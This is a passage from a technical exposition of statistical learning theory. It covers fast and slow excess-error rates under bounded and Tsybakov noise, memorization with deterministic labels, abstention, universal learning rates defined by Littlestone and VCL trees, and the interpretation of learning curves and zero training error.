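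In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) check the condition for bounded noise. Where f disagrees with the Bayes classifier, f is wrong with probability (1 + m(x))/2 and the Bayes classifier is wrong with probability (1 − m(x))/2. The difference is m(x), which is at least γ, so E is at least γ times the probability of disagreement. The condition therefore holds with B = 1/γ and β = 1.

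With β = 1, a finite class has a fast rate. ERM returns f only if f makes no more training errors than h*, which means that the average of Z over the sample is at most 0 although its mean is E. *Bernstein's inequality* bounds the chance of such a deviation using the variance V. For n independent values that lie within 2 of their mean, the probability that their average falls short of the mean by t or more is at most

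exp(−nt²/(2V + 4t/3)).

Here t = E and V is at most B·E. The numerator contains E² and the denominator only E, so one factor cancels and the probability is at most

exp(−nE/(2B + 4/3)).

The exponent is linear in E, as it was for a perfect fit. Hoeffding's inequality has a constant in place of the variance, so nothing cancels there. By the union bound over N classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ the excess error of ERM is at most

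(2B + 4/3)·ln(N/δ)/n.

The next table applies this to a million classifiers with δ = 0.05, when each label flips with the given probability.

| Labels flipped | B | Limit at n = 10,000 | Limit at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.56% | 0.0056% |
| 10% | 1.25 | 0.64% | 0.0064% |
| 25% | 2 | 0.90% | 0.0090% |
| 45% | 10 | 3.6% | 0.036% |
| 49% | 50 | 17% | 0.17% |

The Hoeffding argument gives a limit of 5.9% at 10,000 examples and 0.59% at a million, whatever the noise. At 10,000 examples, this is smaller than the Bernstein limit when 49% of labels are wrong, but at a million examples the Bernstein limit is smaller in every row. Without noise, the general proof gives 0.56% at 10,000 examples, about three times the 0.17% from the direct calculation.

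The excess error can still fall like 1/n when a quarter of the labels are wrong. The formula based on L* does not reflect this, because it uses only the total error of the best classifier. For L* = 10% and 10,000 examples, it gave a limit of 3.2%, about five times the limit in the table. The same 10% error can also come from a much harder problem, in which the labels are fair coin flips on a fifth of the cases and clean on the rest.

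### Noise that approaches one half

In many problems, the labels become uncertain near a boundary. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the label is positive with probability 1 − x. The best threshold is at 1/2, where the margin is zero, so Massart's condition fails for every γ. A threshold at distance u from 1/2 disagrees with the best one with probability u. The average margin between the two thresholds is u, so the excess error is u². The Bernstein condition then holds with B = 1 and β = 1/2.

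Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a condition for such sources in 1999. In the form now called *Tsybakov's condition*, H contains the Bayes classifier and the probability that m(x) ≤ t is at most C·t^α, for some constants C and α. In the example, α = 1 and C = 1. To derive the Bernstein condition, we split the cases on which f and the Bayes classifier disagree by their margin. Those with a margin of at most t have probability at most C·t^α. The others have probability at most E/t, because each contributes more than t to the excess error. Choosing t = E^(1/(1+α)) bounds the probability of disagreement by (C + 1)·E^(α/(1+α)), so the Bernstein condition holds with β = α/(1 + α).

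The proof for a finite class also works for β below 1. The variance is now at most B·E^β, which leaves E^(2−β) in the exponent, and the excess error of ERM is at most

((2B + 4/3)·ln(N/δ)/n)^(1/(2−β)).

The power 1/(2 − β) is 1 at β = 1 and 1/2 at β = 0. Every class satisfies the condition with β = 0 and B = 1, because Z² is at most 1, and *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) recovers the slow rate this way. In the linear-noise example, the rate is n^(−2/3), so ten times as much data reduces the excess error by a factor of 4.6. At n = 10,000 the rate is about 0.22%, between 1/n = 0.01% and 1/√n = 1%.

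Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy extend the bound to VC classes, replacing ln(N/δ) with d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) up to constants. Their proof needs only Vapnik and Chervonenkis's relative deviation bounds, whereas earlier proofs used much more advanced tools from probability theory.

*Estimation bounds and sharp oracle inequalities of regularized procedures* (2017) distinguishes the Massart and Tsybakov conditions, which compare f with the Bayes classifier, from the Bernstein condition, which compares f with the best member of H. The Bernstein condition can therefore apply in principle to a wrong class. But Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy know of no natural classification problem with a wrong class where anyone has shown that it holds.

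### What bounded noise still costs

Even a little bounded noise can restore the logarithmic factor that improper learners remove in the realizable setting. Take the class in which each classifier labels exactly one of 1,383 points positive. Let each label flip with probability 25%, and suppose the sample contains every point seven times. A negative point receives six or seven positive labels with probability 0.13%, so on average this happens to about two of the 1,382 negative points. The positive point receives at most five positive labels 56% of the time. In just over half of all samples, some negative point has more positive labels than the positive one. Without noise, one labeled example of the positive point would identify the correct classifier.

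Hanneke (2015) showed in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* that, under bounded noise, the best possible excess error shrinks like 1/n if the *star number* of H is finite and like ln(n)/n if it is infinite. The star number is the largest s for which there are s points and a classifier h₀ in H such that, for each point, some member of H differs from h₀ on that point and on none of the others. Thresholds have star number 2, because only the two points next to the cut-off can have their labels changed individually. Intervals have an infinite star number, because an interval can contain any one of the points and none of the others.

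Noise also makes it harder to check a classifier than to learn one. Hanashiro and colleagues study a learner that has to do well on k data sources that share one Bayes classifier, such as k hospitals. Up to logarithmic factors, (d + k)/ε examples in total are enough without noise. With noise at a constant rate, the learner needs on the order of

d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples, and for small ε that is no better than learning from each hospital separately. The learner can pool the data to find a good classifier but must then verify it at each hospital. If 25% of the labels are wrong, this means telling an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε, which takes about 1/ε² examples. The alternative is to learn the hospital's own best classifier for comparison, which takes about d/ε. For d = 10, k = 100 and ε = 0.1%, ignoring constants, the total is 110,000 examples without noise and about a million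 with it.

For the same reason, a fast rate does not give the learner an accurate estimate of its own error. If a frozen classifier errs 25% of the time, its measured error on 10,000 new examples has a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. ERM's error may be much closer than that to the error of the best classifier in H, because both classifiers are evaluated on the same noisy labels and most of the noise cancels in the comparison.

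The exact form of the noise matters more for computing time. In 1994, Tom Bylander gave a polynomial-time algorithm for learning half-spaces when every label flips with the same probability. Nobody had a comparable algorithm until 2019 for flip probabilities that vary between examples but stay below a fixed limit. The polynomial-time algorithms known for this varying noise generally guarantee an error near the limit, which may be well above L*.

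### A wrong class without noise

Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*, studied deterministic labels that follow a rule outside H. They argued that when data have a huge number of features, those features together almost determine the label, though nobody may know a class that contains the rule. With deterministic labels, every margin m(x) is 1, yet the rate can still be slow.

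Suppose two classifiers in H, g and h, disagree on ten billion points, and the source draws uniformly from them. We label each point once, by tossing a coin that favors g 50.5% of the time. The labels never change, so there is no noise. But a sample of 10,000 examples has only about a 0.5% chance of containing any point twice, so it looks just like a sample with random labels. On average, g gets 100 more of the sample's labels right than h does, with a standard deviation of 100. A learner that picks whichever classifier makes fewer training errors therefore picks h about 16% of the time, and its accuracy is then one percentage point lower than g's. Storing the labels it has seen does not help, since they cover a millionth of the points.

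Massart's argument fails because it needs h* to be the Bayes classifier. Here h* is g, which is wrong on nearly half the region where it disagrees with h. The learning rate depends on the net advantage of h* over h across that whole region, which can be tiny even if every label is certain. In 2006, Matti Kääriäinen proved a lower bound of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) for this setting. It applies to every learner and every class of infinite diameter, including thresholds, even though their VC dimension is 1.

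### Memorizing the disputed cases

If the diameter K is finite, a large enough sample covers the disputed points and the learner can store their labels, but it must be improper to use them. Suppose a source has only two points, A with a positive label and B with a negative one, and H contains the all-positive and all-negative classifiers. The better classifier is the one that is right on the more common point. If the points have probabilities 50.5% and 49.5%, a proper learner has to find out which is more common. This is the coin game, which takes 1/ε² examples. An improper learner needs only to see each point once. Similarly, Ben-David and Urner describe a class that some learner can learn with about d/ε examples, while every proper learner, including ERM, needs on the order of d/ε².

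Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy give a short proof that memorization achieves a fast rate. Fix any classifier f₀ in H. The learner repeats the stored label for every case it has seen and uses f₀ for all others. To find its average error, draw n + 1 examples, leave out each in turn, train on the rest and count the mistakes on the one left out. The learner errs only if the case appears nowhere else in the sample and f₀ is wrong on it. On each such case, either h* disagrees with f₀, which can happen on at most K different cases, or h* is wrong too. So the learner makes at most K more mistakes than h* over the n + 1 rounds, and its average true error is at most

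L* + K/(n + 1).

This takes about K/ε examples, so it improves on ordinary ERM only when ε is below about d/K.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* reduces the number of samples needed to about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε, ignoring logarithms and the δ terms. The learner predicts the stored label on points it has seen and uses the ERM classifier, instead of an arbitrary f₀, on the rest, so each method compensates for the other's weaknesses.

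To see where the cube root comes from, let two classifiers disagree on K equally likely points, and suppose m examples fall among them. The region then has probability about m/n. ERM is likely to choose the worse classifier only if the better one's net advantage is below about 1/√m of the region. If that happens, the stored labels correct the choice wherever the worse classifier errs on a stored point, which is about m/(2K) of the region. Once m exceeds about K^(2/3), this correction is larger than the loss. The loss therefore matters only for smaller m. It is then at most

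(m/n)·(1/√m) = √m/n,

or about K^(1/3)/n. For K = 1,000,000, the worst case has about 10,000 examples in the region, an advantage of 1%, and stored labels for 1% of the points.

For a class of two classifiers, the theorem gives an explicit sample size of

8·(K^(1/3)·ln(4/δ)^(2/3) + 2·ln(4/δ))/ε.

With K = 1,000,000, ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.2 million examples, compared with 8.8 million from the general agnostic formula and a billion from K/ε. At ε = 1%, the new formula gives about 220,000 and the agnostic one 88,000, so the certainty of the labels does not help at this accuracy. For larger classes, the learner first uses part of the sample to reduce H to a finite list, much as when converting realizable learners into agnostic ones.

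The cube root is the best possible for some classes, up to logarithms. The hard source puts a small probability on many rare points and fixes each of their labels by one toss of a coin with bias of order (d/K)^(1/3). The learner could detect the direction of a much larger bias. If the bias were much smaller, choosing the wrong direction would lose little, and the learner's stored labels would make up for that loss.

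If the diameter is infinite, memorization can still reduce the slow term. For example, suppose the class consists of thresholds whose labels on ten fixed points can be arbitrary. Its VC dimension is at least 10, but changing each classifier on at most ten points turns the class into plain thresholds, which have VC dimension d = 1. The learner can memorize the ten exceptions, so the number of examples it needs is of order 1/ε² plus a term of order 1/ε, up to logarithms. Nobody knows whether the smallest VC dimension reachable by such bounded changes always gives the correct slow term.

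### Losses that allow a compromise

Under some loss functions, the rate is fast even when the labels are noisy, the class is wrong and the best expected loss is far from zero. In the coin game, for example, a learner sees n tosses of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. It then reports a number w, and its loss on a new toss is the *squared loss* (w − y)², where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best report is p, and reporting w instead adds exactly (w − p)² to the expected loss. If the learner reports the fraction of heads it has seen, the average excess loss is p(1 − p)/n. For a nearly fair coin and 10,000 tosses, this is about 0.000025, while the best possible expected loss is about 0.25.

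If the learner must name heads or tails, a coin with a 1% bias raises its error rate by an average of about 0.16 percentage points after the same 10,000 tosses. A small error in the estimate of p can make the learner choose the wrong side, which raises its error rate by the full bias. Under squared loss, a small error in the estimate raises the expected loss by only the square of that error.

The general argument uses the midpoint of two predictors f and g. For every label,

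loss of the midpoint = average of the two losses − (f − g)²/4.

Suppose f and g are both within ε of the best expected loss in the class, and the class is *convex*, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The midpoint of f and g is then also in the class, so its expected loss is no lower than the best, and this implies that the mean of (f − g)² is at most 4ε. Predictors that are nearly tied for best must therefore make nearly the same predictions. For classifiers, we have to assume this through the Bernstein condition, but here it follows from the loss.

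Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, give a two-line proof for any loss with enough curvature. Let w be the parameters of a predictor and w* the best parameters in a convex set. If the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, the mean squared difference between the losses at w and w* is at most G²·‖w − w*‖². If the loss curves upward at least as strongly as c/2 times the squared distance, the excess loss is at least (c/2)·‖w − w*‖². Dividing the first by the second gives the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and B = 2G²/c. They prove that the excess loss of ERM is then at most of order

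G²·ln(n)·ln(1/δ)/(cn)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any value of the best expected loss.

Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) recount in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* that squared loss and logarithmic loss have fast agnostic rates for convex classes, but that ERM has no such guarantee for nonconvex classes. If a class contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1, squared loss equals the number of mistakes, and the learner again has to choose heads or tails. An improper learner can still predict 1/2, because it isn't restricted to predictions in the class.

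A fast rate in squared loss doesn't give a fast rate in mistakes. If the learner reports w and predicts the side that w makes more probable, it chooses wrongly only when w and p lie on opposite sides of 1/2. Its excess error is then at most 2·|w − p|, which is twice the square root of its excess squared loss. An excess squared loss of 0.0025% therefore guarantees only that the excess error is below 1%, and a 1/n rate in squared loss guarantees only a 1/√n rate in mistakes. The midpoint of two classifiers that disagree is not a classifier, so two classifiers that disagree often can still have nearly equal error.

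### Permission to abstain

Abstaining supplies the missing midpoint. In a model that C. K. Chow analyzed in 1970, a classifier may decline to answer at a cost of 1/2 − p, slightly less than the average cost of a random guess. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy proved that for every p > 0, some learner has an expected cost of at most L* plus a term of order

(d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/(pn),

with no assumption about the noise or the class.

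Suppose f and g disagree on a region of probability ρ, and consider the classifier that follows them where they agree and abstains elsewhere. On the region, exactly one of them is wrong in every case, so their errors there average 1/2. Abstaining costs p less than that, which makes the total cost the average of their two errors minus pρ. If the sample can't separate f and g, their errors differ by at most about √(ρ/n), so the loss from not knowing which is better is at most about

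√(ρ/n) − pρ.

This reaches its maximum of 1/(4pn) at ρ = 1/(4p²n). With p = 0.01, an abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, and the loss is at most about 0.25% for 10,000 examples and 0.0025% for a million. Without abstention, the corresponding values of 1/√n are 1% and 0.1%.

The algorithm finds an ERM classifier on the first half of the data and lists every member of H whose training error is nearly as low. For each member of the list, it forms a classifier that abstains where that member and the ERM classifier disagree, and it chooses among these by their loss on the second half. If we replace each abstention with a random guess, the error is at most of the same order as ERM's, up to a logarithmic factor. The abstentions also show which cases cause the slow rate.

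The same algorithm achieves the rate in the entry for bounded noise and a wrong class of diameter K. The learner sets p = γ/2, so that abstaining incurs a loss of (1 − γ)/2, the highest error rate the Bayes classifier can have at any point. Any two members of H disagree on at most K points, so the chosen classifier abstains on at most K points. The learner then draws a third sample and labels each of those points by majority vote. This adds at most order (K + ln(1/δ))/(γn) to the excess error, which keeps the total rate at 1/n. The algorithm needs a lower bound on γ as an input and, like ERM, may be too slow to run on large classes.

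## Learning curves for one fixed data source

The lower bounds of order 1/n and 1/√n both use a data source that depends on the sample size. A practitioner usually collects more data from one fixed source, and the error can then fall much faster than these rates.

The source from the 1/n lower bound has one common point and ten rare points of probability p each. The best learner has to guess the labels of unseen points, so its average error is 5p(1 − p)ⁿ. For a given n, this error is largest when p is about 1/n. The next table compares that worst case with the learning curve for p fixed at 1/10,000.

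| Examples | p fixed at 1/10,000 | Worst p for each n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.045% | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 0.018% | 0.018% |
| 100,000 | 0.0000023% | 0.0018% |

The two columns have the same value at one sample size, after which the fixed source's error falls exponentially. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes the worst-case rate as the upper envelope of many such curves. To observe the envelope, an experimenter would have to repeat the training runs on many sources and keep only the largest error at each n.

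### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues call a class *universally* learnable at rate R if a single learner has average error at most C·R(cn) for every realizable source and all n, where the constants C and c may depend on the source. A PAC guarantee requires the same constants for all sources. In this section, a source also counts as realizable if H contains classifiers with true error arbitrarily close to zero, even if none is perfect.

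Every finite class is learnable at an exponential rate. Let N be the number of classifiers in H and ε the smallest nonzero true error among them. The probability that any imperfect classifier fits all n examples is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ. For a million classifiers and ε = 1%, this bound exceeds 1 at 1,000 examples, so it is useless there, but it is 0.2% at 2,000 and below one in ten million at 3,000. The worst-case rate is slower because it must hold for sources with arbitrarily small ε.

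Bousquet and colleagues proved that every class with at least three classifiers has one of three optimal rates: e⁻ⁿ, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. In the last case, there is still a learner whose error goes to zero on every realizable source. But for any rate that goes to zero, however slowly, every learner has a realizable source on which its error exceeds that rate at infinitely many n. No class has an optimal rate of 1/n² or 1/√n.

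### The trees that decide the rate

A *Littlestone tree* is a binary tree with a case at each node. The two branches below a node stand for a positive and a negative label on that case. For every finite path down from the top, some classifier in H must give all the labels along the path.

An infinite Littlestone tree gives an adversary a winning strategy in a guessing game. Starting at the top of the tree, the adversary presents the case at the current node, hears the learner's prediction, announces the opposite label and moves down the matching branch. Some classifier in H always agrees with the labels announced so far, so the adversary can make the learner wrong in every round. If H has no infinite tree, the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes, although the number can depend on the adversary's choices.

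In a *VCL tree* (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone), each node on level k has k cases, starting with one at the top. A node with k cases has 2ᵏ branches, one for every way to label them, and again some classifier must match each finite path. The cases at each node therefore form a shattered set, and these sets grow with depth, so a class of finite VC dimension cannot have an infinite VCL tree.

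The optimal rate is e⁻ⁿ if H has no infinite Littlestone tree, 1/n if it has one but no infinite VCL tree, and arbitrarily slow if it has an infinite VCL tree.

To turn finitely many mistakes into an exponential rate, Bousquet and colleagues split the data into batches and run the game strategy on each one. For some batch size b, the strategy produces a perfect classifier from a random batch with probability at least 3/4. If b = 100 and n = 10,000, there are 100 batches, and the probability that at least half of their classifiers are imperfect is below 1 in 250,000. If fewer than half are imperfect, their majority vote is perfect. The right b depends on the source, so the algorithm estimates it by testing the batch classifiers on held-out data.

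### Two threshold classes

Thresholds on the whole numbers have Littlestone trees of every finite depth but no infinite one. If the top node is 1,000, the cut-off on the negative branch must be below 1,000, so only finitely many classifiers remain and that branch has finitely many levels. The same argument works for any top node.

A simple learner for this class labels everything positive unless the sample contains a negative example, in which case it uses the largest positive example as its cut-off. Let p be the probability of the largest positive point that the source can produce, and let q be the total probability of the negative points. The learner errs only if the sample lacks that largest positive point or contains no negative points, so the chance of any error is at most (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ. If the source produces k with probability 2⁻ᵏ and the cut-off is 5, then p and q are both 1/32,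 and the bound at 1,000 examples is about 3·10⁻¹⁴. If the cut-off is 20, p and q are about one in a million, and the exponential decline starts only after about a million examples.

Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree, because there is another number between any two. The tree starts at 1/2, goes to 3/4 after a positive label and to 1/4 after a negative one, and keeps halving the remaining interval. The VC dimension is 1, so there is no infinite VCL tree and the optimal rate is 1/n.

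To prove that no learner does better, Bousquet and colleagues pick a random path down the tree and give the case at level k, counting from zero, probability 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. A sample of n examples reaches down to about level log₂ n. With probability of order 1/n, a new case lies below every case in the sample, and the learner can only guess its label. For every learner, some path gives a source, the same for all n, on which the average error is at least 1/(32n) for infinitely many n.

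The same class is much easier to learn from some other sources. Suppose the cut-off is 0.4 and x is uniform between 0 and 1, except that no examples fall between 0.35 and 0.45. A learner that puts its cut-off midway between the nearest positive and negative examples can then make errors only if the sample has no examples within 0.1 of the gap on at least one side. With 100 examples, the probability of that is less than 1 in 50,000.

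### Infinite VC dimension

A class can have fast universal rates even if it is not PAC learnable. Bousquet and colleagues divide a domain into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more points, and let H contain every classifier whose positive points all lie in one block. H has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. But consider a learner that labels a point positive only if it has seen that point with a positive label. For a fixed data source, the learner can err only on the finitely many positive points it has not yet seen, so its expected error falls exponentially with the sample size.

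The class of all classifiers on the whole numbers, by contrast, has an infinite VCL tree. A learner can do little except memorize labels, so its error depends on how much probability lies on points it has not seen. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives two kinds of curve from one model of a learner, e^(−n/K) when K items are equally common and a power law when the k-th item has probability proportional to 1/k^(1+β), as in Zipf's law. In the memorizing example, a sample of n points mostly misses those with probability below 1/n, and under Zipf's law their total probability is of order n^(−β/(1+β)). With β = 1, the error falls like 1/√n, even though the labels contain no noise. With β = 0.1, ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of only 1.23.

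### The agnostic list

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the classification to arbitrary sources, using average excess error instead of true error, and shows that the rate depends on the same trees.

| Class | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e⁻ⁿ | e^(−o(n)) |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | o(1/√n) |
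| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

For finite classes, the error falls exponentially in both settings, but the number of examples needed still scales as 1/ε in the realizable setting and 1/ε² in the agnostic one. Let ε now be the gap between the best true error in H and the next best. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, ERM returns a classifier worse than the best in H with probability at most 2N·e^(−ε²n/2). With a million classifiers and ε = 1%, reducing this bound to 0.2% takes about 414,000 examples, compared with 2,000 in the realizable setting.

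In the second row, the realizable and agnostic rates nearly agree. The rate e^(−o(n)) means that for any function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/ln n, some learner achieves e^(−ψ(n)), but no learner achieves e^(−cn) on every source, even if the constant c can depend on the source. Every infinite class contains an endless sequence of labeled points such that, for each i, some classifier hᵢ agrees with the first i − 1 labels but not with the i-th. Suppose the j-th point has probability 2⁻ʲ and its label flips 25% of the time. A second source is identical on the first i − 1 points but labels every point from the i-th on as hᵢ does, without noise. In a sample of size n from the first source, those points appear about 2·2⁻ⁱ·n times. The chance that their noisy labels all match hᵢ is at least about e^(−0.0027n) for i = 10 and e^(−0.0000026n) for i = 20. When they all match, the learner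 cannot tell the sources apart, so if it predicts the i-th label correctly for the second source, it gets that label wrong for the first. Increasing i brings the coefficient of n in the exponent as close to zero as we like. In the realizable case there is no noise, so seeing the i-th point once is enough to learn its label.

The large difference is in the third row, which includes thresholds on the real line and half-spaces. A rate of o(1/√n) means that on every source, the excess error divided by 1/√n goes to zero. But no learner can guarantee a specific rate faster than 1/√n, not even 1/(√n·ln n). Hanneke and Moran prove this with a random path down the Littlestone tree, as in the realizable case, except that the labels are now coin tosses whose bias shrinks with depth. At the sample size matched to a given level, the learner has seen that level's case many times and still picks the wrong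 label with probability above 1/30.

The rate is slightly better than 1/√n because the source is fixed. In the earlier comparison of two classifiers, an excess error of order √(ρ/n) could go undetected, where ρ is the probability that they disagree. As n grows, the classifiers not yet ruled out agree with a best one on more and more cases, so ρ goes to zero.

In the last row the rates agree because every realizable source is also an agnostic one.

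Only noise affects this list, although a wrong class was usually the more serious problem in the worst case. If the best possible classifier is strictly better than everything in H, an improper learner that approaches the best possible classifier on every source eventually beats H, and its excess error becomes negative. Hanneke and Moran therefore run such a learner alongside their main one and use held-out data to choose between them. In the earlier example with ten billion points and labels that favor g 50.5% of the time, a learner that memorizes labels and guesses elsewhere overtakes g only after about 100 million examples.

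### What plain ERM achieves

Many of the fast rates require specially designed learners. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied the realizable rates that hold for every version of ERM, however it chooses among consistent classifiers. They showed that there are four possible rates, e⁻ⁿ, 1/n, ln(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, showed that there are only three in the agnostic setting. The rate is e⁻ⁿ if H is finite, o(1/√n) if H is infinite with finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow if the VC dimension is infinite.

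| Class | Best learner, realizable | ERM, realizable | Best learner, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Thresholds, whole numbers | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(1/√n) |
| Exactly one positive whole number | e⁻ⁿ | ln(n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(1/√n) |
| Thresholds, real line | 1/n | 1/n | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) |
| Half-planes | 1/n | ln(n)/n | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) |

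ERM does not achieve the exponential rate for cut-offs on the whole numbers when every label is positive. The source is realizable because larger and larger cut-offs have errors approaching zero, but ERM must choose a finite one. If it chooses the largest example it has seen, it mislabels every larger number. When k has probability 2⁻ᵏ, its average error is about 0.72/n. The simple learner described earlier labels everything positive and makes no errors.

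With infinite VC dimension, the gap between ERM and the best learner can be much larger. Bousquet and colleagues give an example in which the points are divided into blocks of size 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each classifier labels at least half of one block positive and all other points negative. Some learner achieves an exponential rate on this class. But if every example is negative, ERM still has to pick a block and label at least half of it positive, and a bad choice of block makes its error fall arbitrarily slowly.

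These rates are for the hardest fixed sources. If there is a positive gap between the best error in H and the next best, ERM's excess error falls exponentially, even with noisy labels. For thresholds on the whole numbers, this happens whenever the source's Bayes classifier has a finite cut-off.

### Reading a measured curve

Test error is L* plus the excess error. A test error curve that falls like 1/n over the measured range does not prove that L* is zero. With d = 10 and L* equal to one in a million, the formula L* + √(L*·d/n) + d/n is 11% above d/n at 100,000 examples and 42% above it at a million. The unknown constants in front of the terms could easily hide differences of that size. Subtracting an estimate of L* does not settle the question either, because under bounded noise the excess error can fall like 1/n even when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

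A learning curve that falls more slowly than 1/n does not rule out realizability. Suppose a source has 1,000 points and draws the k-th with probability proportional to 1/k², and each point has a fixed label. H contains every labeling, so the problem is realizable. The learner memorizes the labels it sees and guesses the rest.

| Examples | Average error | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
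| 100 | 3.4% | |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 3.2 times |
| 10,000 | 0.32% | 3.4 times |
| 100,000 | 0.079% | 4.0 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0093% | 8.5 times |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000053% | 1,700 times |

Up to 10,000 examples, the curve is hard to distinguish from 1/√n, which would improve 3.2 times per row. Past a million, when even the rarest points have begun to appear, the curve falls exponentially. A curve can also stay flat and then drop suddenly. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* cites calculations from statistical physics that show such drops for the perceptron.

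We can sometimes reject realizability from the height of the curve even when its slope doesn't rule it out, because the upper bound for consistent classifiers holds for every realizable source at each n. For d = 10 and 100,000 examples, that bound was 0.33%. If exact ERM has a true error above this, we can reject realizability with 95% confidence. For the class of all labelings of 1,000 points, the same bound is above 100% at 10,000 examples and about 18% at 100,000, so we could not use it to detect a best-in-class error of a few percent at either size.

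## What an observed zero training error shows when realizability is unknown

The fast-rate theorem limits the true error of a classifier with zero training error to (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n, even when the problem is not realizable, that is, when no classifier in H is always right. The theorem does require that H be small relative to n and fixed before anyone sees the data, and that the examples be drawn independently from the source on which the classifier will be used.

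### The theorem without realizability

Suppose H has a million members and the lowest true error among them, L*, is 1%. Each member fits 10,000 examples perfectly with probability at most 0.99^10,000, or about 2·10⁻⁴⁴, so the chance that any of them does is at most about 2·10⁻³⁸. If we see a perfect fit, we can therefore rule out L* = 1%. With 95% confidence, the hypothesis that fits perfectly has a true error of at most 0.17%, so L* is also at most 0.17%.

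Zero training error does not prove that L* is exactly zero, but for most purposes this doesn't matter, because the error bound applies to the classifier we learned.

The 95% is a share of all samples, not of the samples that produce a perfect fit. If a team worked only on problems whose labels are fair coin flips, every perfect fit it found would have a true error of 50%, but the theorem would still hold because such fits would almost never occur. At this sample size the distinction matters little in practice, since δ enters through a logarithm. Replacing δ = 0.05 with δ = 10⁻²⁰ raises the limit on true error from 0.17% to 0.60%. A perfect fit should therefore worry only someone who was almost certain beforehand that every classifier in H has a true error above 0.60%.

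### A class small relative to the sample

A lookup table stores the label of every training case and answers "negative" for all others. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, which make about a million equally likely inputs, and the true rule labels half of them positive. After 10,000 examples, the table has zero training error and a true error of 49.5%. The problem is realizable, because the class of all tables contains the true rule. But the class is so large that the theorem's upper limit on the true error is about 7,300%, which guarantees nothing. Realizability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for zero training error to be informative.

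Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the same test on neural networks. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. The table gives the results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to limit overfitting.

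| Network | Parameters | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

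Guessing among ten categories gives an error of 90%. Fitting the random labels required no change to the training settings and lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million pictures and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

This result limits any error bound for such networks that depends only on the class and n and holds for every data source. The bound must hold for the source with random labels, where perfect fits have an error of 90%, so it cannot be below 90% for any source. The same argument applies to bounds based on *uniform stability*, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when we replace one example. Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm, which was the same for both sets of labels.

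Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters can produce every labeling of n distinct points in k dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is just over 100,000 parameters, less than a tenth of what the networks in the table have.

In the experiment, all four networks reached zero training error on the true labels, and their test errors ranged from 14% to 49%. This does not show that a network trained on the true labels is bad, but training error alone could not have distinguished the best of the four from the worst. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that a proof that the optimizer converges may also be uninformative about generalization, because the optimizer converges just as well on random labels.

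### A class fixed before the data

After seeing the 10,000 examples, we can always define a class whose only member is the lookup table for those examples. With N = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives a limit of 0.03%, while the true error is 49.5%. The limit doesn't apply because the union bound covers only the classifiers we listed before seeing the data, and the lookup table wasn't one of them.

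In practice the mistake is usually less obvious. An engineer tries a small class, finds no perfect fit, and keeps adding features until the 20th class, which has a million members, fits perfectly. The limit of 0.17% for that class does not account for the 19 earlier attempts or for the fact that the engineer would have continued if the 20th had failed.

The repair is to give each classifier a *prior weight* P(h) before seeing the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. We then divide the failure probability δ in proportion to the weights, so that classifier h may contribute at most P(h)·δ. A classifier with true error above ε fits all the examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and setting this equal to P(h)·δ gives

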